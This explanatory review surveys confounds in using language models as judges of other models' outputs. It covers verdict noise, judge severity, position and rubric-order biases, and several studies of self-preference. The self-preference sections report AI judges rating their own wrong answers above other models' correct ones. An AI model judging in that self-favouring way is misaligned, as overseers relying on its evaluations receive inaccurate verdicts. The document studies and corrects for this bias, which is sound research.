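# Confounds in using language models as judges of other models' outputs

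## What a language-model judge is, and what counts as a confound

A language-model judge is a language model that scores, compares, approves or rejects outputs, usually ones written by another language model. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive, and because many outputs (an essay, a business memo, a reply to a patient) have no answer key that a program could check them against. The judge receives a prompt containing the task, the output and some instructions, and returns a verdict. Anything in that prompt can influence the verdict, including details unrelated to the output's quality.

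### Formats and uses

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same task and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it sees one answer and gives it a score, such as 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes both, along with a variant that includes a reference solution in the prompt. It notes that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so comparing many systems pairwise takes a large number of judgments. Pointwise judging takes fewer, but its scores can miss small differences and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts are usually used to build preference data, according to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), while pointwise scores are used where the absolute number matters, as in marking students' work.

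Rubric judging breaks the verdict into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply avoids commas, and computes the score from the answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) point out in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that this removes two problems, because there is no second answer whose position in the prompt could matter and no numerical scale to calibrate. Some rubrics instead offer a list of score levels, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour levels at particular positions in the list.

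Public leaderboards combine these formats. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of office work in which judges apply pass-or-fail criteria to each submission and also compare submissions in pairs for analysis and presentation. One judge decides each check, drawn from a panel of three from different companies to reduce favour towards any one model family. Judges also supply training rewards. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, a frozen judge scores each response against several criteria, and the model in training learns to raise that score. Code review is another large use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that a model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI, and that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Judges can also approve or deny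 actions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate model that does this when a coding agent asks to act outside its restricted environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a similar automatic check on each action had become the default.

### What a confound is

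A confound is something other than output quality that differs systematically between the systems being compared and could explain the result. Suppose a judge tends to favour whichever answer comes first. If system A's answer always comes first, the order is a confound, because A may win only because of its position. If the experimenter shuffles the order, the judge still favours the first answer, but this no longer helps A in particular and instead adds random variation to the verdicts.

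A simple model of a pointwise score helps to keep the possibilities apart:

$$s = q_i + b_j + c_k + \varepsilon$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of output $i$, $b_j$ is the general severity or leniency of judge $j$, $c_k$ is the effect of the setting $k$ in which the judging takes place, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. With real judges, these effects may not simply add, since a setting can affect one judge and not another. But the equation shows why a single score is weak evidence of an output's quality, since the score combines all four terms.

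Noise is the variation in a judge's verdicts when nothing else changes. Language models usually sample their words at random from a distribution, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts. Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times and scored every answer 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10. On average, 13.6% of the pairwise verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. (Yagubyan calls this a flip rate. In work on answer order, the term instead means the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders, and so prefers a different answer each time.) The share of dissenting verdicts varied widely between pairs. The median was only 4% or 6%, depending on the judge, but 28% of pairs had more than 20%. One reasoning question reached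 56%, which is possible because a tie counts as a third outcome.

That 13.6% probably overestimates the noise in ordinary use. Yagubyan chose pairs of nearly equal quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so a judge had little reason to prefer either answer. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so any preference for one position would be counted as disagreement. With the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero, the figure fell to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small irregularities in how the provider runs the model, though answer order could also produce it. The pointwise scores are better evidence of noise because the judge sees only one answer at a time, so order can't affect them. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single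 score has a 95% margin of roughly 1.2 points either way.

Repeating a judgment reduces noise. In the same data, a single pairwise verdict matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time, and a vote over 11 trials matched it 95% of the time. But a bias that affects every trial in the same direction is a confound, and it remains in the average however many trials are run. When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes may be leftover noise, since each majority came from only 20 trials, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a stable majority is correct.

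A constant bias, the $b_j$ in the equation, shifts every score by the same amount. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it by having 12 judges mark the same essays repeatedly. On essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a scale of 0 to 1000. If one harsh judge marks all the essays, the bias doesn't change their ranking. It causes harm when scores are compared with a fixed pass mark or with another judge's scores. In the second case, severity varies along with the things being compared, so it is a confound. Artificial Analysis guards against this by giving each rubric check to the same judge for every model. Self-preference, where a judge favours its own outputs by more than their quality warrants, must also be distinguished from general leniency. Pombal and colleagues observe that a judge that overrates its own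 outputs may overrate everyone's, so they divide the first rate by the second. A judge that is equally lenient to all gets a ratio of 1.

Judges can also disagree without either being wrong, because they apply different standards. Trębacz and colleagues explain that OpenAI's code checker for training should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, whereas the reviewer that engineers see should leave out doubtful problems so that people keep trusting it. One may therefore flag a change that the other lets through. Such a difference is legitimate if somebody chose the standards and the judges follow them, but it is not safe to assume that they do. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 judges definitions of safety that departed from their default standards, and found that the judges were broadly unlikely to change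 their evaluations. Two judges with the same rubric may therefore still be applying different standards.

### The fixed-output test

The basic test for a confound is to hold the output fixed, change one feature of the setting, and see whether the verdict changes. Because the text is the same in both conditions, a difference in quality can't explain a different verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) fixed 1,520 responses before any judging began and then varied one sentence of the judge's instructions, so each response served as its own control. The experimenter also needs to repeat the baseline to measure how much verdicts vary when nothing changes, because ordinary noise would otherwise be mistaken for an effect.

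To count as a confound, the feature must also be one that should not affect the verdict. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judges evaluate every item under six conditions. The task and the answers stay the same, but the order of the answers or the wording of the criteria varies. The order should not change a judge's verdict. However, if the verdict changes because a stricter rubric makes any material error grounds for rejection, the judge may just be following instructions.

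A judge that returned the same verdict for every input would pass the test but be useless, so freedom from confounds does not make a judge accurate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a second requirement, that the verdict should change when a small edit changes the right answer. The study tested judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, which can depend on an edit as small as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Human annotators established which edits mattered. When seven judges were set to comparable levels of steadiness, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them.

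### The 2023 MT-Bench paper

The fixed-output test is easy to run when the suspect feature is outside the text, but much harder when it is part of the text. Zheng and colleagues encountered both cases in the paper that made model judging common practice. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench matched those of human experts 85% of the time, slightly above the 81% agreement among the experts themselves. The paper also named three biases.

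Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed judges the two similar answers in both orders, and found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. When they renamed the assistants in the prompt, the share of cases in which Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75% to 11.2%. Much of its apparent preference for the first position was therefore a preference for the label "Assistant A". Swapping the answers could not reveal this, because whichever answer came first also carried that label.

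Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers whether or not they are better. To test for it, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and put a reworded copy of the list in front of the original, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4.

Self-enhancement bias, now more often called self-preference, was harder to test. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there was little data, so Zheng and colleagues could not tell whether the bias existed. A controlled comparison would need the same answer in two models' styles, and they saw no easy way to rewrite an answer in another model's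 style without changing its quality.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks model X for a draft and then, in the same conversation, asks X to score it out of 10. X gives it 8.1. The user copies the draft into a new conversation with model Y, which gives it 7.2. The lower score doesn't show that Y is the stricter judge, because X was scoring its own draft with the earlier conversation in context, while Y was scoring another model's draft without it.

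| What differs | Judge X, follow-up turn | Judge Y, fresh conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Actual author | X itself | Another model |
| Implied authorship | Draft stands in X's own earlier turn | Draft stands in the user's message |
| Author label | Perhaps none | The user may mention who wrote it |
| Background | The brief, the user's corrections, perhaps older drafts | Only what the user copies across |
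| Earlier verdicts | Perhaps a score or praise for an older draft | None |
| Instructions | A passing request, under the prompt that began the conversation | New wording, perhaps with a rubric |
| Purpose | The conversation may reveal what the score will decide | Probably unstated |
| Model settings | X's temperature and reasoning effort | Y's own |
| The text | Original formatting | A copy that may have lost some |

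Several of these could each plausibly explain the gap alone. Earlier verdicts are easy to overlook, but *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that a previous score can remain in the text a judge receives and pull the next score towards it. The last row is a reminder to check that the output is fixed.

If the copy is exact, the quality term cancels, and the equation gives

$$8.1 - 7.2 = (b_X - b_Y) + (c_{\text{follow-up}} - c_{\text{fresh}}) + (\varepsilon_X - \varepsilon_Y)$$

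Noise alone might explain the 0.9-point gap. If both judges are as variable as Yagubyan's, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 points. Two scores from the same judge in the same setting would differ by at least 0.9 points nearly 30% of the time. Averaging four scores from each judge would halve that standard deviation, and a 0.9-point gap would then be hard to attribute to chance, but we still couldn't tell whether the judge or the setting caused it.

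To separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the setting, the user needs the two missing combinations, X in a fresh conversation and Y in a follow-up turn, with the draft placed where Y's own earlier reply would be. If X then averages 7.3 and Y averages 8.0, the judges differ by only 0.1 in either setting, and the follow-up turn adds 0.8 for both. If X instead averages 8.1 in both settings and Y averages 7.2 in both, the setting has no effect and the gap comes from the judges. Even then, because X wrote the draft, X could be lenient in general or could favour its own work, and either would produce the same four averages. Having both judges score a draft by a third model would help to distinguish these explanations, because X should still score that draft higher than Y does if it is lenient in general, but not if it only favours its own work.

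## The order in which the answers are shown

Judging two answers against each other in one prompt avoids the problem of comparing one judge's 8.1 with another's 7.2, but one answer has to come first. Position bias is the tendency to favour an answer because of its position. The fixed-output test is well suited to studying this bias, because an experimenter can swap the two answers without changing a word of either.

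### Measuring position bias

The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same slot in both orders. Position consistency is the share on which it prefers the same answer both times. If the judge can't declare a tie, the two add up to 100%.

Neither number shows which slot gains. For that, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, introduced preference fairness, which runs from −1 (the judge always picks the first slot) to +1 (it always picks the second). They take the number of pairs on which the judge picked the second slot twice, $r$, and the number on which it picked the first slot twice, $p$, and weight each by its share of the inconsistent pairs. The result is simpler than it looks:

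$$r\cdot\frac{r}{r+p} - p\cdot\frac{p}{r+p} = r - p$$

After rescaling, preference fairness over $n$ forced choices is just $(r-p)/n$.

Suppose systems X and Y each answer 100 questions, and a judge that must name a winner sees every pair of answers in both orders.

| Judge's choice over the two orders | Pairs | X's wins when X is first | X's wins when X is second |
|---|---|---|---|
| X both times | 40 | 40 | 40 |
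| Y both times | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| First slot both times | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Second slot both times | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 46 |

An experimenter who always showed X first would report that X wins 64 to 36, while one who always showed X second would report that Y wins 54 to 46. The flip rate is 30%, position consistency is 70%, and preference fairness is (6 − 24)/100, or −0.18. Across both orders, X wins 110 of 200 verdicts, or 55%. Each system is shown first equally often, so the judge's lean towards the first answer favours neither.

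The average is now fair, but 30 pairs still have no winner. Swapping gives X half of them regardless of the answers' quality. If X's answers were better on all 30, X should have won 70 of the 100 pairs, and if Y's were, X should have won only 40. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that on a flipping pair the judge's accuracies in the two orders add up to one, because the two verdicts pick different answers. If one answer is better, one of the verdicts is right, but the swap can't show which. That may be tolerable for a leaderboard, which needs only the average, but it is a bigger problem for preference data, where each pair needs its own label.

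### Noise, tasks and the quality gap

Some flips are random. A judge that chose by coin toss would pick the same slot twice on half of all pairs without favouring either slot. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated some prompts three times in the same order before testing the effect of order. Their study covered 15 judges and 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software-development benchmark, with over 150,000 judgments in all. The most capable judges gave their most common verdict in more than 95% of the repeated trials, whereas choosing between two options by coin toss would average 75%. GPT-4o repeated itself almost perfectly on MT-Bench, but its position consistency there was only 0.76. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also found highly repeatable judges with severe position bias.

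Position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The slot a judge favoured, and how strongly it did so, could also change between benchmarks. Preference fairness went from 0.01 on MT-Bench to 0.22 on DevBench for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 0.02 to −0.13 for GPT-4. Shi and colleagues attribute such shifts to the task, but they allowed ties on DevBench and not on MT-Bench, which may explain part of the difference.

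Their best-known finding is that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on length. Judges were most consistent when one system was clearly better. This is plausible, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. The study measured the gap by how far a system's win rate, calculated from the same judge's verdicts, lay from 50%. It counted every flip as half a win, so frequent flips pull the win rate towards 50% and make the gap look small. Norman and colleagues' comparison of two test sets avoids this problem. Among 16 judges, the median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. However, two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, flipped less on the harder set.

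### Closely matched summaries

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested what happens when the gap is small. Four models each summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, which gave 1,200 pairs of summaries, and four judges saw every pair in both orders. The longer summary had been winning 74% of the time, so the researchers first made each model revise its summary until it was about a tenth of the article's length. After that, the longer summary won 57% of the time.

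With length controlled, flip rates under forced choice ranged from 24% to 53%. The researchers also varied whether the article came before or after the two summaries. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each judge picked the same slot twice.

| Judge | Article first: first slot twice | Article first: second slot twice | Summaries first: first slot twice | Summaries first: second slot twice |
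|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

A judge that chose at random would score about 25 in every column. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on about half the pairs, as a random judge would, but nearly all its flips favoured the first slot. When the article moved to the end, its preference moved to the second slot. In seven of the eight settings, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. Someone who tested only one layout could easily have mistaken this for a fixed preference for the first or second slot.

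Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it must choose but can't tell which summary is better. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't settle it, because pairs that flipped were barely more similar in wording and meaning than pairs that didn't (0.876 against 0.868 on a standard similarity measure). The researchers attribute the small gap to nearly all the summaries being close paraphrases, which gave the judge little basis for choosing in any pair. A stronger test would be to add pairs with a known difference in quality and see whether the flips disappear.

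### What an "equal" option changes

If a judge falls back on position because it must choose, letting it answer "equal" should reduce the effect of position. It also lets the judge report ties. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that forced choices can't reveal how often a judge rates two answers as equivalent. A judge that picks A 60% of the time might never rate the answers as equivalent, or might do so in most trials and split those trials 60 to 40.

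But the option adds a new kind of inconsistency, in which the judge says "equal" in one order and names a winner in the other. When Zarei and colleagues simply added the option, outright reversals fell in seven of eight settings, but total disagreement between the two orders rose in six. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals dropped from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% became a tie in one order only. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "equal" on only one pair out of 1,200, yet its disagreement between orders rose from 53.2% to 69.8%. The extra option in the prompt had evidently changed how it chose between the other two.

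The "equal" option worked better when the judge first wrote an analysis of each summary on four criteria and then compared the summaries criterion by criterion. Together, the analysis and the "equal" option cut disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with judging each criterion without either. But much of that consistency came from ties. The judges answered "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of the comparisons and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how many of those ties were correct. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how informative the summaries were (a median of 42.7%, against 4.0% for fluency), the criterion on which two summaries of equal length are most likely to differ.

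### Direction and size differ by judge

A flip rate mixes the judge's bias with the difficulty of the pairs. BayesJudge separates them with a model in which $\theta$ is the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and $\beta$ is its preference for the first slot. The log-odds of A beating B are then

$$\ell_{\text{A first}} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{\text{B first}} = 2\theta - 2\beta$$

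With only one order, $\theta$ and $\beta$ can't be estimated separately. With both orders, subtracting the second equation from the first and dividing by four gives $\beta$. In this model, a constant bias can produce flips mainly on close pairs, because the same $\beta$ applies to every pair but reverses the more likely winner only where $\theta$ is smaller than $\beta$ in size.

Zhang and colleagues estimated $\beta$ for three judges comparing news summaries. Negative values mean a preference for the second slot. The estimates were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is compatible with no bias, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When the answers are evenly matched and ties are excluded, these estimates correspond to odds of about 5 to 4, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1 in favour of the answer shown second. In the raw counts, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders on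 794 pairs and the first slot in both orders on one pair.

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that most judges favoured the first answer, so their result does not predict how these judges behave. The same judge can also favour different positions in different experiments. GPT-4o-mini leaned towards the second answer here and in the Guardian experiment, but in Yagubyan's study it chose the first answer in the majority of trials on 21 of 29 questions.

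Anyone who has estimated a judge's order effect can subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) do this with a similar model in *DIAL* and show why it differs from averaging the two orders. Suppose the log-odds in favour of answer A would be 1 without any order effect, and that showing A first adds 2 while showing it second subtracts 2. A then wins 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 61%. Without the order effect it would win 73% of the time. Averaging therefore leaves the right winner but understates the preference, more so for judges with a stronger order effect.

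The method can work even when no pair appears in both orders. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, adding the three comparisons cancels the quality differences and leaves three times the order effect. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, then simulated a badly balanced experiment by keeping mostly judgments made in one order. For the five order-sensitive judges they chose, a method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while theirs stayed stable. Their method assumes that each judge has a single order effect, but the Guardian results suggest estimating it separately for each prompt layout.

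### Position effects with a single answer

Scoring one answer at a time removes the order of the answers, but the rubric still lists its score levels in some order, so choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question. Xu and colleagues separated a preference for a score from a preference for its position by presenting a five-point rubric in ten orders, with each score appearing in each position twice. A judge unaffected by position would pick each one 20% of the time. On one set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often than the last (27.8% versus 16.8%), and GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

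This bias can look like leniency or severity. A judge that tends to pick the last option gives higher scores when the list runs from 1 to 5 and lower scores when it runs from 5 to 1. Two judges that favor opposite ends of the list could therefore seem to have different standards when they differ only in this bias. Xu and colleagues also found that the order of the criteria shifts scores when one prompt covers several.

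Changing the order of the rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes were probably between near-tied answers, since each prompt had only four candidates. Averaging over different orders clearly improved agreement with human raters mainly for the strongly biased judges. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

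### Why studies disagree about its size

Soumik (2026), in a paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, calls position bias negligible, with scores of at most 0.04 for five judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertising, reports that eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31.4% of the time when the order of the replies was swapped. The most consistent judge did so 24.4% of the time. Both results can be right because the tests were so different.

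Soumik measured position bias by showing judges two identical answers and allowing a tie. A judge can easily score zero bias on this test by noticing that the texts are the same and declaring a tie, even if order affects its choice between different answers that are close in quality. The *LLMAdBench* judges could also declare ties, but they compared different answers, and a tie in one order with a winner in the other counted as an error, so the tie option gave them another way to be inconsistent.

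The choice of metric matters as much. Soumik subtracted the share of verdicts for the second slot from the share for the first, so preferences in opposite directions cancelled. Norman and colleagues used a similar measure, the distance between the first slot's win rate and 50%, and got values from 0.002 to 0.192 for 21 judges on MT-Bench. In the Guardian experiment, GPT-OSS-120b with the summaries first flipped on 23.7% of pairs. Its flips were split almost evenly between the slots, so it would score 0.005 on Norman and colleagues' measure, among the lowest of all.

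Judges also differ in ability. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small models on 1,120 pairs and found inconsistency rates of 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Random guessing would give 50% with two options and 67% with three, so guessing can't explain Llama3-8B's rate.

The same judge can show very different position bias in two studies. Claude Haiku 4.5 overwhelmingly favoured the second slot in BayesJudge but scored only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. The cause is unclear because the prompts, tasks and answers all differed, but a low score on MT-Bench would not have justified skipping the swap in answer order when judging summaries.

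## When a judge prefers its own answers: bias, quality or inability to tell

If a judge prefers the same answer when two answers swap places, the swap doesn't explain why. The reason matters most when the judge wrote that answer. A judge may often vote for its own answers because they are better, so frequent votes for them don't prove self-preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues couldn't determine whether their judges had this bias.

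### Four explanations

A judge may vote for its own answer because the answer is better, because it can't tell which answer is right, because the text is familiar to it, or because it recognises the text as its own. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The answer is better | Independent graders prefer it too, and the judge votes against itself when its answer is worse |
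| The judge can't tell | It votes for another model's wrong answer about as often as for its own |
| The text is familiar | It favours any text that it would have been likely to write, whoever wrote it |
| The judge recognises itself | The preference grows with its ability to identify its own text, and remains when the other answers are equally good and equally familiar |

A judge that can't solve a problem may guess, which gives its own wrong answer about half the votes. Or it may try the problem again, make the same mistake and mark its earlier answer right because the two agree. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum page *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggested this second mechanism. This behaviour would look like self-preference, but such a judge should favour any answer containing the same mistake.

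### Recognition and familiarity

A 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued that a model's ability to recognize its own writing contributes to its preference for that writing. They found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other text more often than chance. When they fine-tuned models to get better at this, self-preference on news summaries rose roughly in line with recognition. The judges saw no author labels and judged the summaries in a separate conversation from the one where they had written them, so any recognition had to come from the text.

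Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, object that this work lacked a comparison with human evaluators. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena and measured how often each of eight judges agreed with the site's voters:

$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{human picks own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{human picks other})$$

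GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for its own answers (94.5%), but with only 118 of the 278 votes for the other model's answer (42.5%). The difference, 52.0 percentage points, was the largest of the eight.

However, an unbiased judge can get a high score on this measure if human votes are noisy and its own answers are usually better. Suppose a model's answer is better in 95 of 100 pairs and people vote for the worse answer a tenth of the time. The other model's answer will get about 14 votes, 9.5 of them in pairs where it was worse. A perfect judge would agree with only 32% of the votes for the other model's answers and 99% of the votes for its own, and the difference gives it a bias score of 0.67. GPT-4 won 88% of the votes in the real data, so part of its 0.520 could have come from noise in the votes.

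The same study proposed familiarity as the cause. It measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns the text high probability. Most judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than human voters. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity under that model, so a preference for familiar text could produce self-preference even if the judge doesn't recognise its own answers. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias score, so they couldn't test whether familiarity explained its choices.

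### Subtracting the quality of the answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, remove the quality of the answers by comparing the judge with an independent panel. They assume that a judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a bias that applies only to the judge's own answers. Let $\delta$ be the quality of the judge's answer minus that of its opponent's, and let $b$ be the bias. The judge then prefers its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\sigma$ converts log-odds into a probability, while an unbiased judge would prefer it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score (the *d*ifference between the *b*iased judge and the *g*old judge) averages the gap over all questions:

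$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

In practice, a judge's DBG score is the win rate it gives itself minus the win rate it gets from the gold verdicts, which are majority votes among three other models. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 52.3%. The gold verdicts gave it 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama gave itself 50.0% and the gold verdicts gave it 45.5%, so Llama overrated its own answers by 4.5 points. Without the gold verdicts, Qwen might seem to be favouring itself, because Llama gave it a win rate of only 50.0%.

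The score depends on the opponent as well as the judge. In this model, a bias of 0.4 adds about 10 points to the judge's win rate when the answers are evenly matched, but only 1.5 points when $\delta$ is 3 and the judge would nearly always win without the bias. Two judges' DBG scores are therefore comparable only if the judges were about as evenly matched with their opponents.

The gold verdicts also contain errors. On 100 pairs of answers, human annotators agreed with the panel 74% of the time. The overall win rates were still close (66% from the panel and 63% from the annotators) because most disagreements cancelled out. The panel is therefore better evidence about a judge's average than about any particular answer.

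A bigger problem is that the DBG score removes the effect of answer quality but still counts a weak judge's inability to judge as bias. The score fell from 41.7% for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to 2.1% for the 14B version, and Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger judges are less biased. But a judge that picks at random gives its own answers a win rate of 50%. If those answers are so poor that the panel gives them a win rate of only 8%, the judge's DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference for its own work.

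The researchers also tried to remove each model's style by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-70B. This fits the familiarity explanation, but rewriting would also remove clues that a model might use to recognise its own answers.

### Subtracting the judge's inability

Tasks with checkable answers give more reliable gold labels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven fixed opponents on mathematics, factual questions and code. Better solvers voted for their own answers more often, and those votes were usually correct. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was correct, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were right. That figure doesn't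 prove good judgment, though, because a model that usually has the correct answer in such pairs could score almost as well by always voting for itself.

Cases in which the judge's answer was wrong and its opponent's was right are more revealing. In these cases, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Across the judges, this rate tended to rise with problem-solving ability. Chen, Wei and colleagues call such votes harmful self-preference. The votes are harmful, but they occur only on questions the judge itself got wrong, where it may be unable to recognise the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one.

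Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test this with what they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline. They take a question that the judge $J$ got wrong and an opponent $R$ got right, and record the probability that $J$ votes for its own answer. Then they replace $J$'s answer with a wrong answer from another model $K$, keep everything else the same and measure again. The difference is the extra support that $J$ gives to its own mistake:

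$$\Delta = s_J(\text{own wrong answer}, R) - s_J(K\text{'s wrong answer}, R)$$

Here $s_J$ is the probability that $J$ votes for the first answer in the brackets over $R$'s answer. If several other models got the question wrong, the second term averages over their answers. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means a gold judge considered the answer worse than $R$'s. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is greater than zero.

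The study applied this test to 37,448 queries while reproducing four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results. Its middle column follows from the other two.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, following instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
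| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 38.4% | 26.7% | 11.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The first row confirms the problem with the DBG score. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose the worse answer about half the time whether or not it had written that answer, so its apparent bias came from guessing.

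### What survives the correction

Roytburg and colleagues report that only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, or 28 of 54 experiments, each testing one judge on one dataset. The test is less able to detect bias in strong judges, because they make fewer mistakes to examine. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own wrong answers by 9.4 points, but with only 29 cases the result narrowly missed significance. Some of the findings that failed the test may therefore be real.

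The study also reports that the baseline accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This share is high because the original measure included every vote for the judge's own wrong answer, so a judge that guessed would score about 50%. Most of the reduction comes from removing votes that the judge would also have given to another model's mistake. The remaining difference in percentage points is a better guide to the size of the bias than this percentage.

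On mathematics, seven of the 11 judges had differences at or below zero (five according to the paper's text, but seven in its table), and only Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B passed the significance test. On MMLU, seven of the 11 passed. The bias also remained in all three judges tested on translation and on truthfulness. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the MMLU difference rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3B to 19.3 points at 72B. The 72B model had fewer wrong answers than the 3B model (50 against 173), but these figures still imply about ten extra votes for its own mistakes, compared with about five for the 3B model. In this family, stronger judges favored their own wrong answers more, even after the correction for inability.

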